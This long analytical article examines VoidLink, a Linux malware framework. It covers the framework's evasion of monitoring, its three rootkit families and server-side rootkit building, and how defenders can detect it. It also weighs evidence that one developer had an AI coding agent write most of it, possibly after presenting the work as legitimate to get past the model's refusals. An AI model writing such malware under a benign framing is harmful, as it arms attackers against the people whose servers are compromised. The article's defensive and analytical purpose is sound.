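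Check Point gives the example of a port scan, in which an intruder tries many connections to find out what services a machine offers. When VoidLink detects monitoring and the risk is comparatively high, it scans more slowly and with more control. Security software can easily recognize hundreds of attempted connections within a few seconds. Spreading them over a much longer period makes them harder to tell apart from normal traffic, but the operator has to wait longer for the results.

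Sysdig's analysis of the compiled code also shows that VoidLink adapts its evasion strategy to the security products it detects. Sysdig lists 11 products that the implant looks for, including CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Falco, an open-source monitoring tool. When the implant finds one, it contacts the server at more irregular intervals and allows longer maximum delays. Sysdig also found four named strategies, including one called "paranoid" and another that imitates the traffic of a legitimate application. Cisco Talos also reports that VoidLink adapts to security products, but gives no examples.

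The implant detects security products by the names of their running programs and the folders where they are installed. Sysdig pointed out that the "sysdig" entry matches its free tool, but its commercial product does not use that name. A low risk score therefore doesn't mean that a machine is unmonitored.

The implant mainly responds to the security products it finds by changing its pace and methods. Neither Check Point Research nor Sysdig describes it switching them off. A slower pace helps hide activities made up of many small steps, such as a port scan. It helps less with a single conspicuous event, such as loading a rootkit into the kernel, because a tool that watches for that event can notice it whenever it happens.

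### Three families of rootkit

VoidLink comes with three families of rootkit:

- **LD_PRELOAD** rootkits work outside the kernel and make ordinary programs load the attacker's code, which filters what those programs show.
- **Loadable kernel module (LKM)** rootkits run inside the kernel as add-on modules, which are also a normal way to add hardware drivers.
- **eBPF** rootkits misuse a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, originally for filtering network traffic and monitoring the system.

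The implant examines the system and picks a rootkit to suit it. Sysdig and Elastic found that it can also use two kinds of kernel rootkit together, a kernel module and an eBPF program. According to Elastic Security Labs, this is useful because two common Linux tools for listing network connections get their information from the kernel by different routes, so a rootkit that hides connections from one often fails to hide them from the other. VoidLink uses the kernel module for one tool and the eBPF program for the other. Elastic had rarely seen this combination in real attacks. The developer seems to have found it difficult, since the leaked files included ten successive versions of the eBPF program.

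Each family has drawbacks for an attacker. Rootkits that work outside the kernel are the easiest to install but also the easiest to detect and remove, according to *Hooked on Linux*, Elastic Security Labs' introduction to Linux rootkits. Kernel modules give an attacker much more control, but a mistake in one can crash the whole machine and draw attention to the intrusion. eBPF rootkits avoid many of the checks on kernel modules but usually require high privileges to install.

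Kernel modules also have a compatibility problem. The Linux kernel's internals change from version to version, so a module built for one version may not work on another, and a routine update can break a rootkit. An attacker with access to a hundred servers may find many different kernels on them. Sysdig thought VoidLink had solved this in a way nobody had documented before.

### Is any of it new?

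The Check Point researcher judged that VoidLink was well engineered but contained no new technique. This conflicts with Sysdig's report of the "first documented" use of what it called server-side rootkit compilation, in which VoidLink's server prepares a rootkit on request to fit each victim's system.

Sysdig compared VoidLink's approach with four earlier pieces of malware. One of them, Krasue, carries seven ready-made rootkits and works only on the kernels they cover. Another, Diamorphine, has to be built on the victim's machine, which may not have the tools needed. VoidLink's approach avoids both problems and keeps the implant small. It also makes file-based detection harder, because different victims can receive different rootkits.

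The comparison left out XorDdos, which takes over Linux machines and uses them to flood other systems with traffic. TechCentral.ie's *DDoS malware for Linux bundles sophisticated custom rootkit* (2015) reported the security company FireEye's finding that the attackers' servers automatically built a rootkit for each infected system. Microsoft (2022) found XorDdos variants whose servers also built rootkits to match a victim's kernel.

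Taken literally, Sysdig's claim and the Check Point researcher's therefore cannot both be right. FireEye had documented the same basic idea 11 years before VoidLink. A narrower claim than Sysdig's might be correct, because VoidLink's server can prepare both kernel modules and eBPF programs, while the accounts of XorDdos describe only kernel modules.

Sysdig and the researcher agree much more closely about the framework as a whole. Sysdig concludes that VoidLink's individual techniques are well documented and credits the developer with combining them professionally, which is nearly what the researcher said. Elastic calls VoidLink's use of eBPF to hide connections "rarely documented", but does not call it new. The best-supported view is that VoidLink combines known techniques unusually well, and that a few of them are uncommon.

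This helps defenders, who already have ways to detect many of those techniques. Splunk, which makes software for searching security logs, published *VoidLink Cloud-Native Linux Malware*, a collection of 16 detection rules. Most of the rules look for familiar behavior, such as new scheduled tasks, changes to login keys and attempts to leave a container. Splunk seems to have assembled the collection largely from existing rules. Two are for Windows, and one is named after a different rootkit.

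### What monitoring can still detect

Antivirus software often recognizes malware by its signature, a pattern in the file that matches a known sample. Elastic Security Labs tested how well this works on ten Linux rootkits, not including VoidLink, using the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. On average, about 30 of the 66 engines flagged the original files. The average fell to about 18 when Elastic added a single byte to the end of each file, without changing what the rootkit did.

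The researcher who found VoidLink expects signatures to become even less useful. Signatures based on old code stop working if an attacker can ask an AI model to rewrite the malware in another programming language with almost no effort. He thinks defenders will have to rely more on detecting malicious behavior. The signatures that Talos and Elastic have published for VoidLink can still catch known files, but they are a poor defense against a framework that its developer was changing every day.

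Sysdig found that runtime monitoring, which watches what programs do as they run, can still detect VoidLink despite its rootkits and adaptive behavior. Falco's standard rules include one for programs that run from memory without a file on disk, as VoidLink's implant does when the loader starts it. Sysdig's commercial product also has rules that detect new kernel modules and eBPF programs. Sysdig does not describe a test in which these rules caught a live VoidLink infection, but the rules cover actions that its researchers found in the malware, and anyone can use Falco to check.

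The timing of monitoring matters because a rootkit that is active in the kernel can change the information that security tools receive. Datadog Security Labs' *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits* (2026) argues that loading is the last moment when defenders can trust the kernel's view of an eBPF program. At that point, the kernel is still checking the program, which cannot yet do anything.

Datadog's monitoring software uses that moment to record which kernel functions the program could call. VoidLink depends on a function that can change data in another program's memory. Legitimate monitoring software almost never needs this function in normal use, so Datadog wrote a rule that raises an alert as soon as someone loads a program containing it. Similar rules cover LinkPro and Atomic Arch, two other cases in which attackers used eBPF rootkits. Administrators can make exceptions for trusted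 software that needs these functions.

Monitoring works best if it is already running when the intruder arrives, because monitoring installed later may rely on a kernel that the rootkit has already changed.

Defenders can find evidence on systems that a rootkit on one server doesn't control. Splunk recommends collecting records from containers, Kubernetes and the cloud provider as well as from the Linux machines. Sysdig advises looking for unusual ICMP traffic and for unexpected programs that contact the cloud provider's metadata service. To recognize those programs, administrators need to know which programs normally use that service.

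### Signed modules and independent views

Elastic Security Labs recommends configuring the Linux kernel to accept only signed modules. A digital signature shows that a module came from a source the machine trusts and that nobody has changed it since. Elastic also recommends Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, and kernel lockdown, which can block unsigned modules even when someone with full administrator rights tries to load them. An attacker who had taken over an administrator's account would then find it much harder to install VoidLink's kernel module.

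Module signing addresses only one of the three rootkit families. LD_PRELOAD rootkits don't need a kernel module, and Elastic Security Labs notes that eBPF rootkits can avoid the restrictions of Secure Boot and module signing. Elastic recommends limiting which programs may use eBPF and watching the system logs for the memory-changing function that Datadog's rule detects. Many companies would find it difficult to ban eBPF completely because some of their security and monitoring products use it.

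These measures make it harder to install a rootkit. To find one already installed, Elastic recommends comparing independent views of the same system. For example, an administrator can list the running programs in two independent ways. If a program appears in only one list, a rootkit may be hiding it. The same method works for network connections and kernel modules. Elastic considers it one of the most effective ways to find VoidLink because it doesn't depend on recognizing any particular file.

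A single mismatch between the two checks proves little, because a program that starts or stops between them will also cause one. A match doesn't prove that the machine is clean either, because VoidLink's two kernel rootkits can cover different routes to the same information. Elastic says the method is most likely to reveal hidden connections if the eBPF rootkit is missing or if the two rootkits are not hiding the same things.

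Because the rootkit can filter the results of checks run on an infected system, Elastic advises confirming some of them from a trusted system, for example by starting the machine from separate, clean media so that the rootkit isn't running. This takes the server out of service, so it makes more sense as a follow-up to an alert than as a daily routine.

Sysdig advises replacing the remote-login keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens of any system that shows signs of VoidLink, because an intruder who has copied them could use them to return even after the malware is removed.

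## Why Check Point saw the work of a professional, well-funded group

Check Point published two accounts of VoidLink on 13 January 2026, a technical report and a shorter version for general readers. In the shorter version, it wrote that the design reflected planning and investment "typically associated with professional threat actors rather than opportunistic attackers". A threat actor is a person or group behind an attack. In the technical report, Check Point Research described the developers as highly expert and suspected a commercial purpose, but did not comment on their funding.

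Check Point wrote most clearly about funding on 20 January, when it explained why it had changed its mind and concluded that one person had probably built VoidLink with AI. It said the framework had first looked like "a larger development effort by an advanced actor", and that the plans on the exposed server had, at face value, "suggested a well-resourced organization".

In the Cybersecurity Today interview, released on 24 January, Pedro Drimel, who leads Check Point's cybercrime research team, said his team had wondered whether a big group was creating a commercial rival to existing frameworks. VoidLink seemed so advanced that they had also considered a link with a nation state. Neither account published on 13 January attributes VoidLink to a government.

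### Professional, well funded and state-backed

The descriptions "professional", "well-funded" and "state-backed" often appear together, but each needs its own evidence. A professional does the work for a living and has habits such as testing and documenting code, but may be a freelance programmer with no budget beyond a laptop. A well-funded group can pay for staff, equipment and time, as some ransomware gangs can without government help. A state-backed group works for a government or with its support, but may lack both skill and money.

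On 13 January, Check Point mainly claimed that VoidLink's makers were professional, and it hinted at funding with the word "investment". The company named no known group and said the developers' exact affiliation was unclear. Its phrase "Chinese-affiliated" is easy to misread as a link to the Chinese government. VoidLink's control panel is in Chinese, which is good evidence of the language its makers and intended users read but doesn't identify their employer.

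The cybersecurity news site Red Hot Cyber quoted Check Point as describing resources and planning typical of "professional APT groups", but Check Point had written "threat actors". APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a label that security companies mostly give to groups they link to governments. The change may have come from translation, but it would have led many readers to suspect that a government was involved.

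Observers have long treated an attacker's skill as a sign of state backing. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article in a Columbia University journal, describes a general assumption that more sophisticated attacks involve governments. The article objects that a government may help outside groups or hire them to carry out attacks, so skill is a poor guide to what kind of actor is responsible. *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* (Guitton and Korzak, 2013) also warns that sophistication may not be enough to determine where an attack came from.

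### From the software to its makers

Check Point thought VoidLink was professional work mainly because of its breadth, its use of several programming languages, the knowledge of Linux it required, its documentation and its control panel.

Check Point Research called VoidLink's range of features "unusually broad". An opportunist who wants to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers doesn't need three families of rootkit and a collection of container tools, so the breadth is good evidence of ambition. It is weaker evidence of a large staff, because most of VoidLink's techniques were already well documented and some of its 37 plugins do very little.

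The researchers also inferred "strong proficiency" in Go, Zig, C and React, a toolkit for building web interfaces. Companies often have separate programmers for low-level code and web pages, so this mixture can look like the work of several specialists. But many individual programmers can work in all of them, and one person could have made the sensible decision to use a different language for each part of VoidLink.

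The developers' knowledge of the operating system is harder to judge. A kernel rootkit requires an understanding of Linux that most programmers never need. Sysdig agreed with Check Point that the developer had this understanding. Its researchers found that the Chinese comments in the kernel code were technically precise and that the code allowed for changes between versions of Linux.

Elastic Security Labs read the comments in its own collection of VoidLink's source code differently. Many explained elementary steps, as a tutorial would, such as that a three-line loop decrypts data. Elastic argued that an experienced kernel developer wouldn't write such comments. It also argued that someone who understands the concepts but can't write kernel code from scratch can now produce working rootkits by repeatedly prompting an AI model. Both readings can be right if the developer knew what the rootkits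 had to do and left much of the writing to the model. But the code alone can't show how much of the knowledge in it was the developer's own.

Documentation takes time, and programmers often neglect it. People write it mostly for others, so Check Point Research took VoidLink's documentation as a sign that the malware was a commercial product, though it could equally have been written for colleagues. The leaked plans gave three teams more than 30 weeks of work, which seemed to confirm that the documentation was for colleagues. Sven Rath, the researcher who found VoidLink, told Cybersecurity Today that his team "fell into the trap".

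Check Point concluded from the control panel that VoidLink was meant for real operations rather than experiments. This inference is reasonable, because someone trying out a rootkit has little use for a web page that manages many infected machines. But the panel is weak evidence of how many developers there were, because one programmer can make a panel that looks finished using ready-made parts from toolkits such as React.

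### The missing premise

These five observations point to a well-funded group only if one assumes that software this large and well made takes several skilled people many months, and that somebody has to pay for their time. Check Point did not state this assumption, and the observations themselves are not about staff or budgets. VoidLink's rapid growth added to the impression, because new features every day suggest many developers.

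This premise was reasonable for most of malware's history. *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication* (Porcella, Wadhams and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 456 malware samples from four decades, which found that malware had progressed from small programs by individuals toward larger, modular systems. In ordinary software development, too, people often estimate effort from the amount of code.

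Porcella and colleagues also point out that "sophisticated" has no consistent definition when applied to malware. They define sophistication as the specialized knowledge and effort that went into a program, but say they do not yet know how to measure either directly. They expect a program's quality to be only a partial measure. A program's size can also be misleading, because some malware authors add useless code to get past security tools.

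AI coding tools make quality an even weaker measure of human effort. On 20 January, Check Point wrote that the pace of work on VoidLink resembled that of several professional teams "in the pre-agentic-AI era", meaning before AI tools could carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. Its first report had relied on quality as a measure of human effort, which was sound when a person had to write every line, but by then people no longer had to.

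Other signs indicate a group's funding better than the amount of code it writes. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, a 2017 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, assesses operations using a scheme by David Aitel, a former operator at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The scheme has six parts, including how attackers obtain their tools, how they test them, and how they stay on a machine. Each part ranges from cheap, simple methods to expensive, complex ones.

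The paper puts the Equation group, which is probably part of the NSA, at the expensive end. Its operators obtained design information about hard drives from 12 leading manufacturers and hid code in the software that runs the drives. The code survived even if the victim wiped the drive and reinstalled the operating system. VoidLink's persistence plugins use ordinary features of Linux, so reinstalling the operating system should remove them. None of the plugins that Check Point Research described uses a software flaw unknown to defenders, which can also take a lot of time or money to obtain. VoidLink therefore lacks some of the more convincing signs of a large budget.

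The Belfer Center paper also explains why people tend to exaggerate attackers' abilities. A company that has been breached looks less negligent if the intruders were brilliant. In 2015, the British telecommunications company TalkTalk called one of several breaches "sophisticated and coordinated", and police investigating the breaches arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Security companies can gain publicity by describing impressive adversaries, a practice critics have called "Advanced Persistent Marketing".

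Check Point had the same incentive, but it corrected its account within a week. The corrected story was at least as good for publicity, since a new era of AI-generated malware made as strong a headline as a skilled team, if not a stronger one. Still, a company that cared only about publicity could have kept quiet about its first mistake, but Check Point's researchers publicly admitted that AI had fooled them.

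### Three possible customers

Check Point Research left open whether VoidLink was meant as a legitimate product for penetration testers, a tool for the criminal underground, or a product built for a single customer. The shorter account also mentioned a "shared platform" but did not explain who would share it.

If VoidLink was built as a legitimate testing product, that would explain its documentation and its resemblance to Cobalt Strike. The plugins for wiping evidence fit this purpose less well, because a client who pays for a test wants to know what happened, though testers sometimes imitate criminals closely. VoidLink could also have been built for sale to criminals, who would want those plugins and could use the panel to build their own implants and add private tools. But Check Point reported no advertisement or price. VoidLink would need neither if a single customer had commissioned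 it. That customer could be a company, a gang or a government, but Check Point did not identify one.

In all three possibilities, VoidLink was built for somebody else. A developer could also have built it for personal use, or started it without knowing who might want it.

Only a commission implies that someone might have paid in advance. A developer who hopes to sell a product has to do the work before being paid, and may never find a buyer. The suspected commercial purpose was therefore not evidence that VoidLink's makers were well funded.

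### "Defense contractor grade"

Cisco Talos separately called VoidLink a "defense contractor grade" framework on 10 February, citing its ability to record every action for later review and its three user roles (SuperAdmin, Operator and Viewer). Talos doesn't list what each role permits, but says the framework gives people who are not operators a means of oversight. A manager could presumably watch an operation without being able to interfere with it.

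Talos wrote that similar frameworks seldom have such roles, but that the roles are crucial when an operation needs legal and corporate oversight. Hired testers may need records to show a client what they did and to which machines. For criminals, the same records could become evidence if the police seized the server, although a gang leader might want them for monitoring subordinates.

Porcella and colleagues note that malware authors usually avoid accountability by removing logs or making communications anonymous. VoidLink removes logs from the victim's machine but keeps records of its own operators' work. This unusual combination is one reason Talos couldn't rule out that the VoidLink activity it had seen was part of a red-team exercise.

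User roles and activity records are also standard in business software, so a developer can copy the idea without having worked for a defense contractor. They are reasonable evidence of the customers VoidLink's developer had in mind, but they don't show that any such customer existed.

Talos compared VoidLink with Manjusaka and Alchimist, two closely related frameworks it has studied in research going back to 2022. Both drew on Cobalt Strike and Sliver, another framework for controlling implants, but were quick to set up because they used what Talos calls a single-file infrastructure. Neither had a built-in way of breaking into a machine. Talos thought VoidLink kept the single-file approach and was a "giant leap" in a predictable evolution. If so, its developer had earlier designs to learn from.

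Talos already knew of Check Point's finding about AI when it published its judgment. It wrote that a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in the reported two months or so without an AI coding tool. The phrase "defense contractor grade" therefore describes the product. It doesn't mean that only a defense contractor could have made VoidLink, and it doesn't support Check Point's first view of the people behind it.

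### Signs of careless work

Rhys Downing of Ontinue argued that VoidLink's code did not show the habits of professional malware developers. He said professionals keep log messages short or cryptic, avoid structured documentation in the code, put stealth before readability, and remove debugging information. The implant he examined had descriptive labels for each stage of its start-up, detailed debugging messages and formal success messages. He concluded that no one had done much to check the AI tool's work.

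Downing did not compare VoidLink with a set of professional malware, so his list is based on experience. On Cybersecurity Today, Rath, a former red-teamer, made the same point about debugging symbols. He said the AI tool left them in because the developer had presented the project to it as legitimate software, which doesn't need to hide how it works.

This explanation makes coding habits less useful for identifying a person. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) warns that attackers who adopt AI agents with shared capabilities may leave more similar traces. A debugging message left in a program could then reveal more about the tool than the person using it.

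In January, Check Point Research interpreted these as development builds, which is also the obvious reply to Downing. Debugging information helps a programmer find faults, and there is little reason to remove it from a version that will be out of date the next day. The test plugins also fit this interpretation.

Ontinue called its file a "production binary" and argued that VoidLink was a deployable implant with real infrastructure behind it. But the file was on Check Point's list of samples, and a developer needs a working server to test an implant as well as to attack someone with it. Cisco Talos took a middle position, calling VoidLink a "near-production-ready proof of concept". The reply weakens Downing's argument considerably, since even a careful professional might leave such material in an unfinished program.

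A professional group would have every reason to guard unfinished source code, so the unprotected server is hard to excuse. The Belfer Center paper treats repeated or serious mistakes as signs of a less sophisticated operation. It also says that capable groups sometimes choose simpler methods on purpose, but a group seems to have little to gain from exposing its own work. Professionals can make a mistake too, so the open server doesn't prove that an amateur was responsible, but it is better evidence about the developer's working habits than the debugging messages are.

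### The product and its maker

Three of Check Point's premises (the breadth, the programming languages and the control panel) describe the product, and they remained true after the company changed its mind about who had made it. The product also shows knowledge of Linux, but the developer and the AI tool may each have supplied part of that knowledge. Only the documentation directly described the makers, and its plan for three teams was misleading.

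Check Point continued to rate the software highly. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) calls the results "indistinguishable from professional team-based engineering". This is too strong if it means that nobody could have detected the AI tool's role without the leaked plans. On 16 January, four days before Check Point's correction, Sysdig had estimated from the code alone that the probability of AI assistance was 70 to 80 percent. It thought a skilled developer had most likely used AI to work faster. Its clues included debugging messages in a perfectly uniform format and the placeholder name "John Doe". A more careful developer could have removed both without making VoidLink less capable.

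## What the leaked project files showed about its author

Some of the files on VoidLink's exposed server came from TRAE, an AI-assisted programming environment made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Developers can have the AI agent in such a tool write, test and revise much of their code with little supervision. VoidLink's developer used TRAE SOLO, which Check Point Research describes as the paid tier.

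TRAE automatically creates helper files that preserve some of the guidance a developer gives the AI. VoidLink's developer apparently copied these files to the server with the source code, and the open directory exposed them all. Check Point did not have the full conversation, but a Chinese document summarizing the first exchange suggests that the developer started with notes on the design of a C2 platform and a small existing codebase, and asked first for a design and a plan. Check Point thinks the existing code was later completely rewritten. The developer may have framed the opening instructions to get past the model's refusals.

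Rath told Cybersecurity Today that Check Point's researchers did not know which AI model had done the work. He believed the developer had used a MacBook. A leading coding model needs far more computing power than a MacBook has, so he thought the developer had probably used a model hosted by a company.

The server also held a large collection of planning documents in Chinese. Check Point lists 11 kinds, including coding rules, progress reports, bug reports and test results. Check Point thought a large language model had written them because they were so detailed and consistently formatted. Rath also noticed what he called grandiose statements. Style is weak evidence, since some people write tidy documents. The TRAE files are much stronger evidence because the tool produced them.

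### A 30-week plan and a working program in a week

The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, divides 20 weeks of work among the Core, Arsenal and Backend teams. Check Point calls this the initial schedule and says the project was also presented as a 30-week effort, so the plan probably grew. On the 20-week schedule, three real teams would have finished in mid-April 2026.

A test report dated 4 December, a week after the first plan, shows that VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code, an average of about 12,500 lines a day. Nobody could type that much working code in a day, and even 15 programmers would each have had to write more than 800 lines every day.

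Line counts are a rough measure, because they often include comments, which AI tools write in large numbers, and some of the code may have come from the developer's existing codebase. But the researchers also had other evidence, since the daily builds had gained features much faster than planned.

The plan called for 20 or 30 weeks of work, but the program was working after one. A large, well-funded group might finish ahead of schedule, but a gap this wide would be strange. Check Point looked for another explanation and found signs that an AI model had written the plan. Calcalist's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, an Israeli news report based on Check Point's findings, explains that the model estimated how long a human team would need and then did the work itself, so the three teams existed only in the documents.

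The 30 weeks are therefore a poor measure of how much time the AI saved. In March, Check Point Research wrote that AI had completed in under a week "what normally would have been a 30-week engineering effort". But the 30 weeks came from the AI-generated plan, and nobody had independently estimated how long people would have needed. Check Point Research also treated an early version as the finished product. VoidLink worked on 4 December, but it gained features throughout the month, and its mesh network was still incomplete in January.

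The claim that the developer needed less than a week also depends on when the work began. Rath said six days, but the two dated documents are seven days apart. Neither figure includes time spent on the earlier notes and code. File dates can also be wrong, because a developer can change them and copying a file sometimes resets them.

The end of that week is better established than the start, because VirusTotal, whose records the developer does not control, had a compiled version by about 4 December. No independent record confirms the start date, and Cisco Talos's evidence of earlier victims casts doubt on it.

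### Repeating the work

Check Point also tested whether TRAE could have written VoidLink. The researchers gave the leaked specifications to the regular version of TRAE, which was enough because the design already existed. The model gradually produced code that Check Point judged similar to VoidLink's in structure and content.

This supports the claim that AI wrote VoidLink. If the tool had produced unusable code, or a program with a completely different structure, Check Point's explanation would have been much harder to believe.

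But the specifications set out VoidLink's structure, features and coding style, so anyone who followed them would have produced something similar. Check Point had also compared the coding rules with the real source code, and they matched so closely that it had little doubt the code was written to follow them. A disciplined human team can also follow written rules, so to show that the similarity pointed specifically to AI, Check Point would have needed a comparison, such as code written by people from the same specifications.

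Check Point published no measure of how similar the two sets of code were. It showed the files the model had created by the end of the second stage of the plan, but did not report how long the work took or whether the result could do everything VoidLink can. It said the choice of model affects the quality and style of the code, so an exact match was unlikely.

The test also started after the design was finished, so it can't show that someone with only an idea could have had a working framework a week later, or how much the original developer contributed to the design. It can't show how many people worked on VoidLink either, since two developers could have used the same tool with the same documents.

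### Was the AI's role invisible?

Check Point discussed VoidLink again in two later reports. Its digest of AI threats, published on 29 March, has a section on VoidLink headed "The standard we measure against", in which Check Point Research wrote that the AI involvement was "invisible until it was exposed" by the developer's mistake. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July 2026, used VoidLink as a case study and said that nothing in the finished code had revealed AI involvement.

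This contradicts Sysdig's estimate, based on the code alone, that AI assistance was 70 to 80 percent likely. Sysdig cited the uniform debugging messages, the placeholder name, the "v3" label on the plugin interface and all the plugins, and program replies that looked like templates with every possible field filled in. Sysdig saw the uniform numbering as a sign of AI, whereas Rath had taken the number 3.0 as a sign of maturity.

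Sysdig does not explain how it arrived at its figure, so the figure is best read as an expert's judgment. Each clue could have another explanation. For example, a careful programmer may format every message the same way, and people used "John Doe" as a placeholder long before language models existed. But Sysdig's general conclusion was right, and it published that conclusion four days before Check Point's second report.

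Ontinue and Elastic Security Labs found more signs, but only after Check Point had published the answer.

| Company | Timing | Material | Signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | 16 January, before Check Point's second report | Compiled programs and some rootkit source code | Uniform debugging messages, a placeholder name, "v3" labels and template-like replies |
| Ontinue | 9 February | One compiled implant | Misnumbered start-up phases, detailed messages and rows of equals signs |
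| Elastic | After Check Point's second report | Source code for the rootkits | Numbered lists of fixes, tutorial-style comments and notes on alternative approaches |

Signs of AI are easier to find when an analyst already knows that AI was involved. Ontinue's Rhys Downing searched the implant with scripts for suspicious patterns, including dividers made of rows of equals signs. Human programmers also use such dividers, and he did not report how often his scripts would flag software written entirely by people.

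In one version of the rootkit, Elastic Security Labs found a list of changes in five phases, which covered, in order, security flaws, stealth, compatibility, stability and defense. Each fix in the code was numbered to match its phase. Elastic thought this looked like the record of a conversation in which someone had asked a model for one kind of improvement after another. Other comments contained a proposed approach followed by an attempt at a different one, as if the model had left some of its reasoning in the code.

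Most analysts would not have seen these comments, because comments normally disappear when a program is compiled. An analyst with only the compiled implant could still find the debugging messages and labels, but the source code contained much more evidence of the AI's role.

The July report also argues more generally that when attackers use AI only to write malware, the AI involvement is invisible afterwards, because the finished program contains no AI and behaves like any other malware. The premise is right, but the program's code can still contain traces of how it was written, as VoidLink's did.

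Check Point stated the claim more cautiously elsewhere. The March digest says in its key findings that AI-assisted development is "not always obvious from the final product", and Check Point Research's online summary of the July report says AI's role is "often invisible". Both statements are compatible with Sysdig's findings. On the evidence from VoidLink, the signs of AI were visible but inconclusive, and Check Point's own researchers needed the leaked files to recognize AI's role.

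In March, Check Point drew on the case to advise analysts to assume by default that malware authors have used AI, even without visible signs. The signs were visible in VoidLink, but the advice is still sensible because an analyst who follows it will be less likely to mistake a large, polished program for the work of a large team.

### How much the developer contributed

Check Point says that AI wrote VoidLink "almost entirely". Sysdig credited the developer with more of the work. It thought AI had produced the repetitive parts, such as debugging messages and templates, while a skilled person supplied the security expertise and overall architecture. Sysdig's reasons included the deliberate choice of Zig, the knowledge of the kernel, and practical features such as resumable downloads and several fallback methods, which suggested experience of real attacks or red-team work.

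The leaked files weaken some of this evidence. They show that the AI turned the developer's early notes into a detailed architecture, and the planning documents include technical research on eBPF, so some of the knowledge Sysdig attributed to the developer may have come from the model. Sysdig also counted the fluent, technically precise Chinese comments as a sign of human expertise. But TRAE's instruction document and the AI-generated plans were in Chinese too, so fluent Chinese doesn't show that a person wrote the comments.

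Elastic Security Labs, which had the source code and knew about Check Point's findings, concluded that VoidLink was clearly not the work of an AI model alone. It pointed to rootkits compiled for particular kernels, which suggested testing on real systems, and to scripts containing the addresses of real cloud servers. It also thought ten successive versions of the eBPF program showed genuine debugging. Elastic thought a person had most likely set the requirements and tested the results, while the model wrote the code and revised it in response to errors.

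The repeated versions are the weakest of these signs, because AI agents can also test and revise their own code. The server addresses are better evidence, since someone had to set up the servers and decide what to use them for.

Ontinue's finding of little human review doesn't contradict this, because a developer can check whether a program works without reading its code closely or removing the debugging messages. Check Point Research compares the developer to a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what to build and checks the results. The files support this description better than an exact division of the work. "Almost entirely" is a reasonable judgment, but nobody has published a count of the lines that the developer wrote or changed by hand.

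The narrower claim that AI wrote much of VoidLink is very well supported by TRAE's own files, the pace of development and signs that three other companies found in the code. Cisco Talos and S2W also say the developer used an AI-based programming environment, and S2W names TRAE. But both published after Check Point, so their agreement adds little unless they examined the evidence themselves.

### One developer or a few?

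The evidence for a single developer is weaker. An AI invented the three teams, but that doesn't prove only one person was involved. Two or three people sharing an AI tool could have worked just as fast.

A single developer is still the simplest explanation. The TRAE files describe an exchange between one user and an AI agent, and Check Point reports no messages between colleagues or signs of different people's work in the source code. An organized group might have been more likely to notice that its server was open. None of this rules out a partner who helped with the design, tested the malware or paid for the servers.

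On 20 January, Check Point wrote that VoidLink was "likely under the direction of a single individual". Its blog post *VoidLink Signals the Start of a New Era in AI-Generated Malware* similarly refers to "what appears to be a single actor". On Cybersecurity Today, Rath said that the team was "pretty much sure". By March, the word "likely" had disappeared, and the digest said that the leaked materials revealed a single developer. The July report also states this as fact.

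Neither later report gives new evidence for the stronger wording. Check Point may have become more confident for reasons it hasn't published, but the public evidence still supports only the original "likely". Other companies don't seem to have tested the claim independently. S2W refers to both "developers" and "the VoidLink developer" in the same summary, and Elastic's account uses both "developers" and a single "operator".

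### Whether it took much skill

Several of the companies concluded that AI had made this kind of malware easier to produce. Check Point's blog post says that AI "lowers the barrier to high-complexity attacks", Ontinue warns that less skill is needed, and Elastic makes the same point about kernel rootkits. These statements don't mean that almost anyone could have made VoidLink, though they are easy to misread that way.

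Rath told Cybersecurity Today that the idea that AI makes malware easier to develop was "only partly true". In his view, VoidLink's author no longer had to write the code by hand, but still had to understand systems engineering, malware and Linux to specify what the program should do. His team leader, Pedro Drimel, agreed that a very junior developer could not have managed it.

Jim Love, the host, objected that if AI can write the specifications as well as the code, the developer may not need to know much about either. A friend of his had built a sophisticated, legitimate Linux application and used ChatGPT to write the specifications. Rath accepted that an AI had helped write VoidLink's specifications, but said the developer still had to know which features to ask for. Drimel added that someone had to set the requirements for checking that each stage worked.

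Their answer is plausible, but nobody has identified the developer or published anything about the developer's background. In March, Check Point Research credited the developer with "deep security knowledge". It based this on the planning documents as well as the software, but an AI helped to write both. Its conclusion therefore has some of the same weakness as its first account of VoidLink's makers. Check Point's replication doesn't help settle the question either, because professional malware researchers ran it using finished specifications.

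Other cases in Check Point's reports suggest that access to an AI model is not enough without technical skill. The March digest says that most people on criminal forums ask a model for malware as if they were using a search engine, and still get relatively unsophisticated results. Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives*, a blog post about the digest, credits "a single experienced developer" with work that once needed a team. The July report describes a ransomware group called The Gentlemen, whose administrator used AI to build a management tool in three days but warned the other members that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

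These examples suggest that more than a little skill was needed, but they don't show how much. To find out, researchers would have to compare people of different abilities using the same tools, and count failures as well as successes. The answer would also change as the models improved, so Rath's view in January 2026 may not hold for later tools.

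## Whether VoidLink was finished and used in real attacks

A working prototype does what its developer intended, at least on the developer's own machines. A deployable tool has everything an operator needs to install it on someone else's server and control it. A tool is in use once someone has done that. An attacker can use a tool that is still a prototype, and a finished tool can go unused.

VoidLink was a working prototype by 4 December 2025, the date of the test report on the exposed server. It was probably deployable by January. Sysdig traced the path from the first loader to the implant, and Check Point Research found a server and control panel that already worked together. The mesh network was unfinished, but an operator didn't need it to attack an ordinary server with an internet connection. There is much less evidence that anyone used VoidLink, and most of it comes from Cisco Talos.

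### Prototype or deployable tool

| Company | Date in 2026 | Description of VoidLink | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | 13 January | In-progress builds | None seen |
| Ontinue | 9 February | A deployable implant, "not a proof of concept" | None reported |
| Cisco Talos | 10 February | A "near-production-ready proof of concept" | Several, from September to January |
| Elastic Security Labs | Undated (detection rule from 12 March) | A rootkit in "production-ready form" by its third generation | None named, but use inferred |

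Check Point and Ontinue disagree less than their wording suggests, because an implant can be unfinished and still usable. Check Point was judging whether the developer had finished VoidLink, while Ontinue was judging whether an attacker could use it. Ontinue did not have a newer or more complete file, since the implant it examined was one of the seven that Check Point had already listed.

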